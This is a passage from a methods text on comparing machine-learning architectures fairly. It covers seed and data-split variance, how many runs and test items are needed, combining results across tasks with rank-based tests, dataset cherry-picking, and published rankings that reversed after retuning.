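The calculations so far compare two trained models, which is enough for someone choosing one of them to download and use. A claim that one *architecture* is better also covers the models other people would get by training it again, and their test results depend on the training seed, the data split and the hyperparameter search as well as the test items.

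Bouthillier and colleagues measured these sources of variation separately on five tasks, including image classification on CIFAR-10 and two language tasks with BERT. They changed one source at a time, training 200 models with different initial parameters, then 200 with the training data in different orders, and so on. To vary the data, they sampled each training set with replacement from the full collection and tested on the examples not drawn. To vary the search, they ran 20 independent searches of 200 trials with each of three search methods.

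Redrawing the data changed the scores most. Changing the initial parameters usually produced less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the data order. Hyperparameter searches produced, on average, about as much variance as changing the initial parameters did. The combined noise was about as large as the typical improvement between successive published results on the same benchmarks. Most of the effect of redrawing the data seems to come from the limited number of test items, since $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ is the number of test items, predicted the observed spread well on the three classification tasks.

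The common practice is to tune once and then average several runs that differ only in their initial parameters. Those runs share a data split and a hyperparameter choice, so their scores are correlated. If the correlation is $\rho$ and one run has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $k$ runs has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

Adding runs shrinks only the first term. If the correlation $\rho$ between runs is 0.1, averaging a hundred runs is about as precise as averaging nine independent ones. In the experiments, averaging up to 100 runs with new initial parameters was at best as precise as averaging two repetitions of the whole pipeline, including the hyperparameter search.

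Repeating the hyperparameter search 100 times took 1,070 hours, while searching once and then doing 100 runs took 21 hours. Varying the data split, data order and initial parameters together across those 100 runs took no extra compute and gave an estimate as precise as 2 to 100 repetitions of the full search, depending on the task. For most researchers, this is the sensible compromise between compute and precision.

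### Later measurements

The relative size of the sources of variation depends heavily on the task. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) studied image generators, which researchers usually compare by FID, a measure of how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones (lower is better). They trained 25 copies of one model and generated ten sets of images from each. FID averaged 34.7, with a standard deviation of 0.44 between training runs and 0.14 between image sets from the same model. Papers in this field that report error bars usually generate more images from one trained model, so their error bars reflect only the smaller source of variation.

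They also varied each source of randomness in training separately. The random noise that this kind of model adds at each training step gave a standard deviation of FID of 0.34, initial parameters 0.29 and data order 0.22. If these sources were independent, their combined standard deviation would be 0.50, more than the 0.44 they observed, so the effects overlap. When they fixed all three, leaving only tiny rounding differences between graphics cards, the trained parameters still differed by 5% to 6%, but the standard deviation of FID fell to 0.05. The variation in FID stayed at roughly 1% to 2% of the score even with larger models and longer training.

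Fine-tuning can be noisier still. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 items. They had spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes, all smaller than this 7.7-point range.

Small error bars can also mislead if the reruns leave out important sources of variation. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of models that interpret images and video, three runs of one model with different seeds had standard deviations below 0.5 points on every task measured. All three runs used the same trained model, which always chose its most likely answer, so the scores could hardly differ. As the benchmark's documentation points out, these standard deviations don't measure how much the scores would change with other test items.

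When retraining would take too much compute, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the spread of scores over a training run's last few checkpoints as a substitute for the spread across seeds. This is better than no estimate, but all the checkpoints share one seed, so their scores can be close together and still be unrepresentative of other seeds.

### How often one architecture beats another

Bouthillier and colleagues suggest comparing architectures A and B by training them in several pairs of runs, where the two runs in each pair share the same data split and, where it makes sense, the same seeds. They then calculate $P(A>B)$, the fraction of pairs in which A scores better. To estimate the uncertainty, they resample the pairs with replacement many times, recalculate the fraction each time, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values. They conclude that A is better if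 the bottom of that range is above 0.5 and the top is above 0.75.

If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread and the runs are independent, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to an average lead of about one run-to-run standard deviation. Detecting it with 5% false positives and 5% false negatives takes

$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.645+1.645}{\sqrt{6}\,(0.75-0.5)}\right)^2 \approx 29$$

runs of each architecture. A probability of 0.55 would take more than 700.

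In simulations based on the five tasks, comparing single runs against a threshold the size of a typical published improvement missed about 75% of real improvements and falsely declared a winner about 10% of the time. Averaging 50 runs with the same threshold missed about 90%, because the threshold was about two standard deviations and was not lowered to reflect the extra precision. The new criterion missed about 30%, with about 5% false positives.

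However, the criterion is lenient about the size of the advantage. A range from 0.52 to 0.78 passes, even though A may win barely more than half the time. The bottom of the range is a better guide for a reader who needs a substantial advantage.

### Choosing the best seed

A researcher can also tune the seed like any other hyperparameter. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small CIFAR-10 network with 10,000 seeds and got accuracies from 89.01% to 90.83%, with a mean of 90.02%. On ImageNet, 50 seeds of each of three pretrained networks gave ranges of about half a percentage point, and differences of either size were enough to support a publication.

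The CIFAR-10 range is about what 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with the observed standard deviation of 0.23 would give, so there is nothing special about the best seed. Picard's more worrying point is that researchers can search over seeds without meaning to. Every harmless change to a model's code produces a new random run, so a researcher who keeps the changes that raised the score is partly selecting lucky runs.

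In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) tested whether lucky seeds produce better models. He trained a CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times and split the test set into two halves. The quarter of the runs that did best on one half averaged only 0.02 points above the overall mean on the other half. The runs got different test images right, but nearly all were equally good on new images.

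This makes it possible to compare three ways of reporting several runs. The first two columns below are Jordan's estimates of how much the runs varied in measured accuracy and in true accuracy on new data. The last two are calculated from those estimates for five runs, assuming normal distributions and a validation set as noisy as the test set.

| Model and task | SD of test accuracy | SD of true accuracy | True gain from best of 5 by validation | Reported gain from best of 5 by test |
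|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network, 64 epochs | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 network, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| BERT-base on MRPC | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| BERT-large on MRPC | 2.24 | 2.08 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The mean test score of the five runs estimates what someone who trains once will get, and it is the most precise of the three numbers. The test score of the best run by validation score estimates what someone who trains five times and keeps the run that validates best will get. It is less precise than the mean because it comes from a single run. Selecting a run this way is legitimate if every architecture gets five runs. It is pointless for the fully trained CIFAR-10 network but very useful for BERT-large, whose fine-tuning sometimes goes badly wrong. Choosing the run with the best test score is tuning on the test set, and nearly all of the 0.93-point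 gain it gives BERT-base is illusory.

Bethard (2022) argues in *We need to talk about random seeds* that researchers should optimise the seed like any other hyperparameter. Bethard also found that more than half of 85 language-processing papers used seeds in risky ways, such as training with one fixed seed. Jordan's results suggest that optimising the seed is worthwhile only where training is unstable or too short.

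### One seed and two versions of a transformer

Abu Ayyash (2026), in *Three-Phase Transformer*, gives a recent example of a comparison that changed with more seeds. The architecture divides a transformer's internal vectors into $N$ equal channels and rotates each by a different angle. Abu Ayyash compared $N=3$ with $N=1$ in models of 123 million parameters trained on Wikipedia text. With seed 42, $N=3$ had the lower perplexity (16.06 against 16.17) and led at all 30 evaluations during training. Two more seeds reversed the result:

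| Seed | $N=3$ | $N=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.24 | 16.11 |
| 42 | 16.06 | 16.17 |
| 100 | 16.21 | 16.01 |
| Average | 16.17 | 16.09 |

The average difference is 0.08 in favour of $N=1$, with a standard error of 0.09. Seed 42 happened to be the best of the three for $N=3$ and the worst for $N=1$. With that seed, $N=3$ led at all 30 evaluations, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because they all came from the same two training runs.

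Seed 42 also exaggerated a gap in the other direction. In models of 5.5 million parameters, $N=1$ led $N=3$ by 0.27 with that seed, which was the worst of five for $N=3$. Using the five-seed average for $N=3$ reduces the lead to 0.22. This is still several times the run-to-run standard deviation of 0.05, so $N=1$ is probably better at that size, though $N=1$ was run only once.

A single seed was enough for the main result. The 123-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 16.06, compared with 17.31 for an ordinary transformer, and this difference is about 13 times the standard deviation of the model's own runs. Abu Ayyash did not measure the baseline's noise, but it would have to be far larger than the model's to change the conclusion.

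### Choosing the number of seeds and test items

A researcher should estimate the noise before the main comparison. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running a pilot with about ten seeds and using the standard deviation of the paired differences as the estimate. Fewer seeds give a very rough estimate. If the scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be from half to six times the value measured from three runs, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times the value measured from ten.

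The next step is to decide, before seeing the main results, how large a difference would matter. For a deployed classifier, this might be the smallest gain that would justify replacing the current model.

The number of seeds and items then follows from where the noise comes from. Suppose single runs of A and B differ in correctness on a fraction $d$ of items, and two runs of the same architecture differ on a fraction $r$. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of true accuracy between runs. With $S$ runs of each architecture on the same $n$ items, the variance of the gap between their average scores is approximately

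$$\frac{d-r}{n} + \frac{r}{nS} + \frac{2\tau^2}{S}.$$

The first term shrinks only with more test items, and the last only with more training runs. The first two terms appear in Miller's formula for asking a language model the same question several times, and retraining adds the third. All the inputs come from the pilot. $d$ and $r$ can be computed from its saved predictions, and $\tau^2$ is roughly the variance of test accuracy across seeds minus $r/2n$, the same subtraction Jordan used to separate true from apparent variation.

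The smallest gap that the researcher can detect with 80% power is 2.80 times the square root of this variance. With $d$ at 6%, $r$ at 4% and $\tau$ at 0.1 points, it is, in points:

| Test items | 1 run each | 5 runs each | 20 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

So five runs each and 10,000 items are enough to detect a half-point gap. With one run each, the researcher would need about 50,000 items. The earlier figure of 18,800 was lower because it was for two particular trained models and left out variation in training. If $\tau$ were above about 0.13 points, no test set would be large enough with one run each.

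Where training is erratic, the last term dominates and each architecture needs $2(2.80\,\sigma/\Delta)^2$ runs, where $\sigma$ is the run-to-run standard deviation. For reinforcement learning on language models, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a $\sigma$ of about 5 points, so detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99. Testing each model more thoroughly doesn't help much in such cases. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares an LSTM with a network that has no memory on small grid-world tasks, detecting a 5-point gap would take 43 seeds with one evaluation per run and 36 with three.

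### When the gap is too small to resolve

If the gap is smaller than the experiment can detect, the experiment did not determine which architecture is better. To conclude that the two are practically equivalent, the whole 95% interval for the gap has to lie within the range of differences that don't matter. If differences under one point don't matter, an interval from −0.4 to +0.6 supports equivalence, but an interval from −1.5 to +2.5 is inconclusive.

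For the two 123-million-parameter transformers, three pairs of runs give an interval for the perplexity difference from about 0.3 in favour of $N=3$ to 0.5 in favour of $N=1$. Judging by the noise in those runs, detecting a true difference of 0.08 would take between 20 and 35 seeds of each version. Someone who doesn't care about differences of half a point can choose on other grounds, such as training time, which was about 7% shorter for $N=1$ in Abu Ayyash's implementation.

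Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest accuracy difference, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point difference. They could not run that many seeds in either case. They reported that they could not tell the recipes apart on accuracy, except for one effect that recurred across 15 separately trained models. Their main claims were about properties that barely changed with the seed, such as the language the model reasoned in.

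A researcher who can do more runs should fix the number in advance. Testing after each added seed and stopping as soon as the gap becomes significant raises the false-positive rate well above 5%, because every test is another chance for a false positive.

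## Combining results from many tasks

Most benchmarks have more than one task, so a comparison produces several test errors for each architecture. To judge which architecture is better overall, we have to combine each one's errors into a single number. Both the method of combining errors and the choice of tasks can change which architecture looks better.

### Twenty tasks and nine variants of one network

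*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks about short computer-generated stories. Each task tests one skill, such as counting objects or finding a path between rooms.

In *End-To-End Memory Networks*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015) used bAbI to test a network that stores a story's sentences in a memory and searches it up to three times before answering. They held out 10% of the training data to choose the architecture and hyperparameters. On some tasks a run could fail badly depending on its starting values, so they trained each model ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error. This rule is reasonable here because the ten runs share a configuration, and a run that never learned the task will usually have a high training error.

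They reported test errors on every task for nine variants of the network. These are three of the nine, with 1,000 training questions per task:

| Variant | Mean error (%) | Failed tasks | Tasks with the lowest error of the nine | Mean rank among the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, one model for all tasks | 12.4 | 11 | 6 | 3.1 |
| Random noise, one model per task | 13.9 | 11 | 6 | 3.8 |
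| Shared layers, one model for all tasks | 15.2 | 10 | 7 | 4.0 |

("Random noise" means adding empty memories during training, and "shared layers" means using the same parameters in every search of the memory. The last two columns are calculated from the per-task errors, and a tie for the lowest error counts for each variant in it.)

The first variant has the lowest mean error and the best mean rank. The third fails the fewest tasks and most often has the lowest error. In a direct comparison of the two, the first has the lower error on 11 tasks and the third on 9.

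Most of the 2.8-point gap in mean error between these two comes from one task, basic induction. In one example, the model reads a story that mentions a white swan and then has to say what colour Greg the swan is. The first variant had 2.7% error on this task and the third had 51.0%, a difference that adds 2.4 points to the third's mean. Without induction, the means are 12.9% and 13.3%.

A "failed" task is one with more than 5% error, a threshold that Weston and colleagues call arbitrary. Each task has 1,000 test questions, so the standard error at 5% error is about 0.7 percentage points. A model with a true error of 4.5% would fail about one time in five. With 10,000 training questions per task, Sukhbaatar's best model failed three tasks, one of them with an error of 5.3%. With three more correct answers on that task, it would have failed only two, the same number as an older network trained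 with labels marking which sentences mattered for each answer.

The result of a later comparison also depended on the induction task. Henaff, Weston and colleagues (2016) introduced a network called EntNet in *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks*. They trained it ten times on each task and kept the run with the best validation score. Its mean error over the 20 tasks was 0.5%, against 2.8% for the best earlier network, DMN+. But DMN+ had 45.3% error on induction, and both networks averaged about 0.6% on the other 19 tasks. Each network had the lower error on eight of the 20 tasks, and they tied on four.

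Bansal, Neelakantan and McCallum (2017) then reported a mean error of 0.3% for their network, RelNet. They kept the best of five runs by validation score and copied EntNet's results, which were the best of ten runs. The extra runs favoured EntNet, so they can't explain RelNet's lead. RelNet got 57 of the 20,000 test questions wrong and EntNet got 108. Two tasks account for 36 of EntNet's 51 extra errors.

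### One configuration for all tasks, or one for each

With several tasks, a researcher can choose one configuration for all of them or tune separately on each. Let $V_t(a,\lambda)$ be the validation error of architecture $a$ with configuration $\lambda$ on task $t$, and let there be $m$ tasks. The two rules are

$$\hat\lambda_a = \arg\min_\lambda \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^m V_t(a,\lambda) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat\lambda_{a,t} = \arg\min_\lambda V_t(a,\lambda).$$

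The shared rule suits readers who will apply the published settings to a new task without tuning, while the per-task rule suits those who will run a new search for each task. Weston and colleagues wanted the shared rule for bAbI, and asked researchers to evaluate a single model on all the tasks without tuning for each.

Per-task tuning cannot give a higher average validation error than a shared configuration, but it can give a higher test error because each choice uses less data. Holding out 10% of a task's 1,000 training questions leaves 100 for validation. For a model with 10% error, the standard error is 3 points on one task and 0.7 points on all 2,000 held-out questions together. Choosing among nine variants with 100 questions is mostly luck unless their error rates differ widely.

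In Sukhbaatar's results, choosing the variant with the lowest test error for each task, out of nine, would give a mean error of 10.0% and eight failed tasks, compared with 12.4% and eleven for the single variant with the lowest mean error. This is the most that per-task choice among these variants could have gained, and choosing on validation data would gain less.

Tasks can share parameters as well as a configuration if researchers train one model on all of them. For the random-noise network, this joint training lowered the mean error from 13.9% to 12.4% with 1,000 training questions per task, but raised it from 6.6% to 7.5% with 10,000. Learning from the other tasks probably helps most when each task has little data of its own.

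Mixing results from separate and joint training in one table can reverse a ranking. Henaff and colleagues compared EntNet, trained separately on each task, with the DNC, a network for which only joint-training results were available. EntNet's mean error was 0.5% and the DNC's was 3.8%. When they also trained EntNet jointly, the DNC's best seed did better than EntNet's best seed. That comparison was also uneven, because the DNC had 20 seeds and EntNet had five, and the DNC's results varied more between seeds.

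### Four ways to combine the errors

Suppose three architectures have these test errors (%) on four tasks:

| Task | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 30.0 | 38.0 | 40.0 |

Four common rules pick three different winners:

| Rule | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 12.1 | 13.9 | 14.3 | A |
| Mean rank | 2.25 | 1.75 | 2.00 | B |
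| Tasks won | 1 | 1 | 2 | C |
| Mean normalised error | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.50 | C |

The normalised error on each task is 0 for the best architecture, 1 for the worst, and in proportion for any in between.

Mean error gives the most weight to tasks with large differences, and here task 4 determines the result. Using the mean is right if every mistake is equally bad and future work will involve a similar mix of tasks. It makes no sense if the tasks use different units, such as accuracy on one and squared error on another.

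Mean rank avoids the problem of units and gives every task equal weight, but B's lead of 0.1 points over A on task 1 then counts as much as A's lead of 8 points over B on task 4.

Counting wins ignores everything below first place. It also penalises similar architectures, since two of them may split the wins and leave a different one in the lead.

Normalised errors preserve the size of the gaps between architectures, but their scale depends on the worst architecture in the table. Suppose the researcher adds a broken architecture D, which has 100% error on tasks 1 and 2 and the same errors as A on the others. The normalised errors of A, B and C become 0.07, 0.21 and 0.50. C falls from first to last of the three, although the original errors of A, B and C have not changed. Scaling each task's errors between fixed reference points, such as a standard baseline and a perfect score, prevents this.

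### Testing for a difference across tasks

The usual statistical procedure for comparisons over many datasets comes from a 2006 paper by Janez Demšar, who recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two architectures. The test ranks the datasets from the smallest difference between the two errors to the largest, ignoring the sign, and adds up the ranks of the datasets that each architecture won. If the architectures are equally good, the two sums should be similar.

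RelNet and EntNet differ on 15 of the 20 bAbI tasks, so the ranks add up to 120. The ranks of RelNet's wins sum to 89 and those of EntNet's wins sum to 31. If the networks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 10% of the time, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level.

The lead looks more convincing when individual questions are counted. If the errors were independent, the difference between 57 and 108 wrong answers would have a standard deviation of about 13 questions, and the lead of 51 is four times that. But the question count is evidence about these trained models on these 20 tasks, while the Wilcoxon test assesses whether RelNet would tend to win on other tasks of the same kind. The test treats the 20 tasks as a random sample, which they aren't, since Weston and colleagues designed each one to test a separate skill. *Unveiling Statistical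 Significance of Online Regression over Multiple Datasets* (2025) notes that it also assumes the differences are spread symmetrically. The 10% is therefore a rough guide.

For more than two architectures, Demšar recommended starting with the Friedman test, which asks whether all of them could be equally good. With $k$ architectures on $N$ datasets and mean ranks $R_1, \dots, R_k$, *MARS* (2026) gives a statistic that is equivalent to

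$$\chi_F^2 = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\Big[(R_1-\bar R)^2 + \dots + (R_k-\bar R)^2\Big],$$

where $\bar R = (k+1)/2$ is the average of all the mean ranks. For Sukhbaatar's nine variants on 20 tasks the statistic is about 42, far above the 15.5 needed at the 5% level, so at least some of the variants differ.

The next step is to find out which ones. Demšar used the Nemenyi test, under which two architectures differ significantly if their mean ranks are further apart than the *critical difference*

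$$CD = q_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},$$

where $q_\alpha$ comes from a standard table and is 3.10 for nine architectures at the 5% level. Here the critical difference is 2.7 ranks. The leading variant has a mean rank of 3.1, so it is significantly better than the three variants with mean ranks of 6.3, 6.5 and 7.3, but not the other five. The three variants in the table above are all within one rank of each other. It would take about 180 tasks for the gap between the first and the third to reach the critical difference.

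One complaint about this test is that it misses real differences when there are few datasets, because it uses a single strict threshold for every pair. *The Heterogeneous Ensembles of Standard Classification Algorithms (HESCA)* (2017), a paper on a method that combines several standard classifiers, replaces the test with a Wilcoxon test for each pair and the *Holm correction*.

Nine architectures make 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce 1.8 false positives on average, so some correction is necessary. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by 36 and so requires a p-value below 0.0014 for every pair. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. It gives the same protection against false positives and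 finds at least as many differences. Comparing only one new architecture with its eight rivals requires correcting for eight comparisons instead of 36.

A more serious complaint is that the Nemenyi test's result for two architectures depends on which others are in the table. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) demonstrates this with seven real classifiers on 54 datasets. It compares two of them ten times, each time adding a different pair from the other five to the pool. The difference was significant in seven of the ten comparisons, though the two classifiers' accuracies did not change. A Wilcoxon test avoids this problem because it uses only the results of the two classifiers being compared.

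None of these tests can show that two architectures are equally good. *Time for a change* (2016) instead proposes Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the probability that two classifiers are practically equivalent and the probability that either one is better.

### Picking the tasks

All of these calculations assume that the researcher did not choose the tasks by looking at the results. Suppose two architectures are equally good, so that each has an even chance of winning any task, and both run on 20 tasks. The chance that a given one wins at least four is

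$$1 - \frac{1 + 20 + 190 + 1140}{2^{20}} = 99.9\%.$$

So researchers proposing either architecture can almost always find four tasks on which it wins and publish only those. They can find eight such tasks 87% of the time. If they had named the four tasks in advance, the chance of winning all four would be one in 16.

In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ran 13 forecasting methods, from simple classical formulas to transformers, on 13 datasets and counted how many methods would look best on some favourable subset. Papers in the field typically use three to six datasets.

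| Datasets reported | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | not given here | 77% |

Depending on which four datasets were chosen, six of the 13 methods could be called the best. One transformer could rank first on a selection of up to five datasets, though it ranked anywhere from first to last on single datasets. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%. Roque and colleagues also count an accidental choice of unrepresentative datasets as cherry-picking, and a reader usually can't tell whether the choice was deliberate.

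Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018), in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, used a deliberately silly method to show how reporting results on only selected datasets can mislead. The archive is a collection of datasets for classifying time series, and a standard baseline gives each series the label of its nearest neighbour in the training set. Their mock report on a new distance measure, FQT, covered 20 datasets, and FQT had a lower error than the baseline on all of them, by 0.8 to 6.8 points. The numbers were real, but FQT is the ordinary distance computed after deleting the first quarter of every series. On the full archive of 85 datasets, it won by at least a point on 19 and drew or lost on 66, including one where its accuracy was 23 points lower.

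Twenty wins out of 20 would easily pass any of the tests above, even if the datasets were chosen because the method won on them, so a significance test doesn't protect against cherry-picking. Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, proved that reporting more datasets can make the problem worse. If an author reports the best third of the available datasets, the average gain on them stays inflated by roughly the same amount however many there are, but the gain needed for significance shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number reported. As long as the author reports fewer than half of the available datasets, having enough of them always makes it possible to claim a significant improvement where there is none.

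In one experiment, boosted trees beat logistic regression on average across 66 classification datasets, but reporting only the five best datasets for logistic regression gave a p-value of 0.0026 in its favour. One proposed remedy is for someone else to draw a few datasets at random and compare the average gain on them with the published one. With five random datasets, this check detected the selection in 959 of 1,000 trials.

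Researchers can have honest reasons to use a subset of datasets, since a slow method may only be practical on small ones, and Dau and colleagues praise papers that explain this. But the rule for choosing the subset should not depend on the results. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) tested rules that describe each dataset by features such as its size and then select a varied or typical set. In time series classification, the best rule chose five of 112 datasets, and the ranking of models on those five had a correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking. On 30 recommender-system datasets, such rules did little better than random selection.

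### Picking everything else

The datasets are only one of the choices that a researcher could adjust after seeing the results. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, took a finished comparison of 13 methods for predicting patient survival on 18 cancer datasets, and analysed it in every combination of:

- nine groups of datasets (all 18, or those above or below the median on one of four characteristics)
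- two performance measures
- four ways to fill in results for runs that had crashed
- four ways to combine datasets (mean, median, mean rank and number of wins)

This gives 288 analyses, all defensible. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one analysis, and four others came second. Even the remaining method, which ignores all information about the patient, reached third place. Ten methods were last or tied for last at least once.

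Researchers are unlikely to run all 288 analyses to favor a method, so Nießl and colleagues also changed one choice at a time, keeping whichever option most improved a given method's rank. Eleven of the 13 methods needed at most two changes to reach their best rank under this process. The performance measure and the group of datasets affected the rankings most. The combining rule generally mattered less, but switching from the mean to the median caused the largest change of any single switch.

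Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, found much the same on a larger scale. They ranked seven algorithms for spotting unusual data points in 1,016 benchmark settings, varying the datasets (from a pool of 690), the metric, the hyperparameters and the random seeds. Five of the seven came first in more than 10% of the settings. But the effect had limits, since one of the other two came first only once and the other never did.

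With 100 datasets per benchmark, an algorithm's rank typically varied by about 0.34 places between settings, while the average ranks of the best and worst algorithms were 1.5 places apart. The choice of datasets and hyperparameters caused most of the variation, and random seeds caused very little. The hyperparameters were drawn at random, so tuning each algorithm on validation data might well have made the rankings steadier. Klüttermann and colleagues recommend at least 200 datasets, which would reduce the variation to about 0.2 places, but few benchmarks are that large. With 20 tasks or fewer, a researcher can at least fix the list of tasks and the combining rule before the first run, and publish every per-task result so that readers can try other rules.

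## Architecture rankings that changed after retuning

Several research groups have retuned the older architectures in a published ranking and found a different order. An early case comes from language modelling, where each of a series of new recurrent networks (which read text one word at a time and carry a memory forward) had scored better than the last. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018) tuned several recurrent networks with the same large automatic search. The LSTM, a design from the 1990s, beat its successors once the search had found good regularisation settings for it, which keep a network from memorising its training data.

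Every architecture got the same kind of search, so extra tuning of the LSTM probably doesn't explain the result. Later studies vary more in whether they search each architecture the same way. Retuning only the older architecture can produce a false reversal as easily as it can reveal a real one, so in each case below it matters which models the researchers tuned, with what budget and on which data.

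### Graph transformers and the Long-Range Graph Benchmark

Each layer of a message-passing network carries information only one edge further, so distant nodes need many layers to influence each other. A graph transformer connects them directly. Dwivedi and colleagues built the Long-Range Graph Benchmark in 2022 to test whether this helps, and reported that transformers performed much better than message-passing networks.

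In *Where Did the Gap Go?*, Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues (2023) retuned three message-passing networks (GCN, GINE and GatedGCN) and one transformer, GPS, limiting every model to about 500,000 parameters. They started from a default configuration and changed one setting at a time: dropout rate, number of layers, learning rate, depth of the final prediction step, and the extra inputs describing each node's position in the graph. Then they tried the best values together. They tested about 12 configurations for each message-passing network and 14 for GPS, which had two more settings to tune, and slightly fewer on the larger datasets. They ran each configuration once, kept the one with the best validation score, and averaged its test score over four seeds.

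| Model | Peptides-func (higher is better) | Peptides-struct (lower is better) | PascalVOC-SP (higher is better) | COCO-SP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.593 → 0.686 | 0.350 → 0.246 | 0.127 → 0.208 | 0.084 → 0.134 |
| GINE | 0.550 → 0.662 | 0.355 → 0.247 | 0.127 → 0.272 | 0.134 → 0.213 |
| GatedGCN | 0.607 → 0.677 | 0.336 → 0.248 | 0.287 → 0.388 | 0.264 → 0.292 |
| GPS (transformer) | 0.654 → 0.653 | 0.250 → 0.251 | 0.375 → 0.444 | 0.341 → 0.388 |

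After retuning, all three message-passing networks overtook GPS on the two peptide datasets, where models predict properties of small protein fragments. On Peptides-struct, replacing the networks' single final linear layer with a two-layer network closed almost the whole gap with nothing else changed. The same change helped GPS little, probably because its layers can already process information from the whole graph.

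On the other two datasets, which consist of images cut into patches, GPS stayed ahead. On PascalVOC-SP, GatedGCN scored 0.388 after retuning, above the 0.375 in the original GPS paper, so retuning only the message-passing networks would have appeared to reverse the ranking. But the same search raised GPS to 0.444. Much of the improvement on this dataset came from rescaling the input features to a common range, a standard step in computer vision that nearly all earlier work on the benchmark had left out. On COCO-SP, retuning widened GPS's lead over GatedGCN from 0.077 to 0.096.

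The task in the fifth dataset, PCQM-Contact, is to predict which distant atoms in a molecule end up close together in space. The score depends on how highly a model ranks each true pair among all candidate pairs. After retuning, GINE was marginally ahead of GPS (0.351 against 0.350). When Tönshoff and colleagues rescored the same predictions from the same trained models, removing other true pairs and each atom's pairing with itself from the candidates, GPS led GINE by 0.470 to 0.462.

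### Classic networks on 18 node-classification datasets

In node classification, the model labels the nodes of a graph, such as the articles in a citation network. Published results had put graph transformers ahead of the classic message-passing networks on most of the standard datasets. Luo, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, retuned three classic networks, GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT. They took their search space from Polynormer, one of the strongest transformers. It covered three learning rates, three widths, four dropout rates and one to ten layers, with normalisation and residual connections as options. (A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train.)

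They also retrained seven transformers in the same search space, adding the settings specific to each, and averaged five runs for every result. The main text doesn't say how many configurations each model received or which data were used to choose between them, so the study is harder to judge than the one by Tönshoff and colleagues.

The best classic network beat the best transformer on 17 of the 18 datasets. Most of these wins were narrow, with a median margin of 0.37 points. Only three margins were above one point, and the largest was 5.1 points on a graph of protein interactions. Some of the narrow wins could easily reverse with new seeds.

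In the published results, Polynormer scored higher than GCN on all 18 datasets. After Luo and colleagues retrained both models, GCN scored higher on 13 of them. Retraining raised GCN's score by 5.1 points on average and Polynormer's by only 0.1.

### New settings or new parts

It is debatable how much of GCN's improvement deserves the name "tuning". On the Roman-Empire dataset, which links the words of a Wikipedia article by order and grammar, different studies have reported very different accuracies for a model called GCN:

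| Version of GCN | Accuracy on Roman-Empire (%) |
|---|---|
| No added parts | 44.4 |
| With a small two-layer network after each message-passing step, and other additions | 73.7 |
| Retuned by Luo and colleagues | 91.3 |
| The same, without residual connections | 74.8 |
| Polynormer, for comparison | 92.7 |

The first row comes from *Position: Graph Learning Will Lose Relevance Due To Poor Benchmarks* (Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues, 2025). They reran a 2023 benchmark's baselines with the reported hyperparameters but without the parts the benchmark's creators had added. The drop may overstate the value of those parts, since the hyperparameters suited the fuller version and nobody retuned the bare one. Still, a range of 47 points within one "architecture" is larger than most differences between architectures. Residual connections contributed the most to the 91.3%, and whether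 to use them is as much a design decision as a hyperparameter setting.

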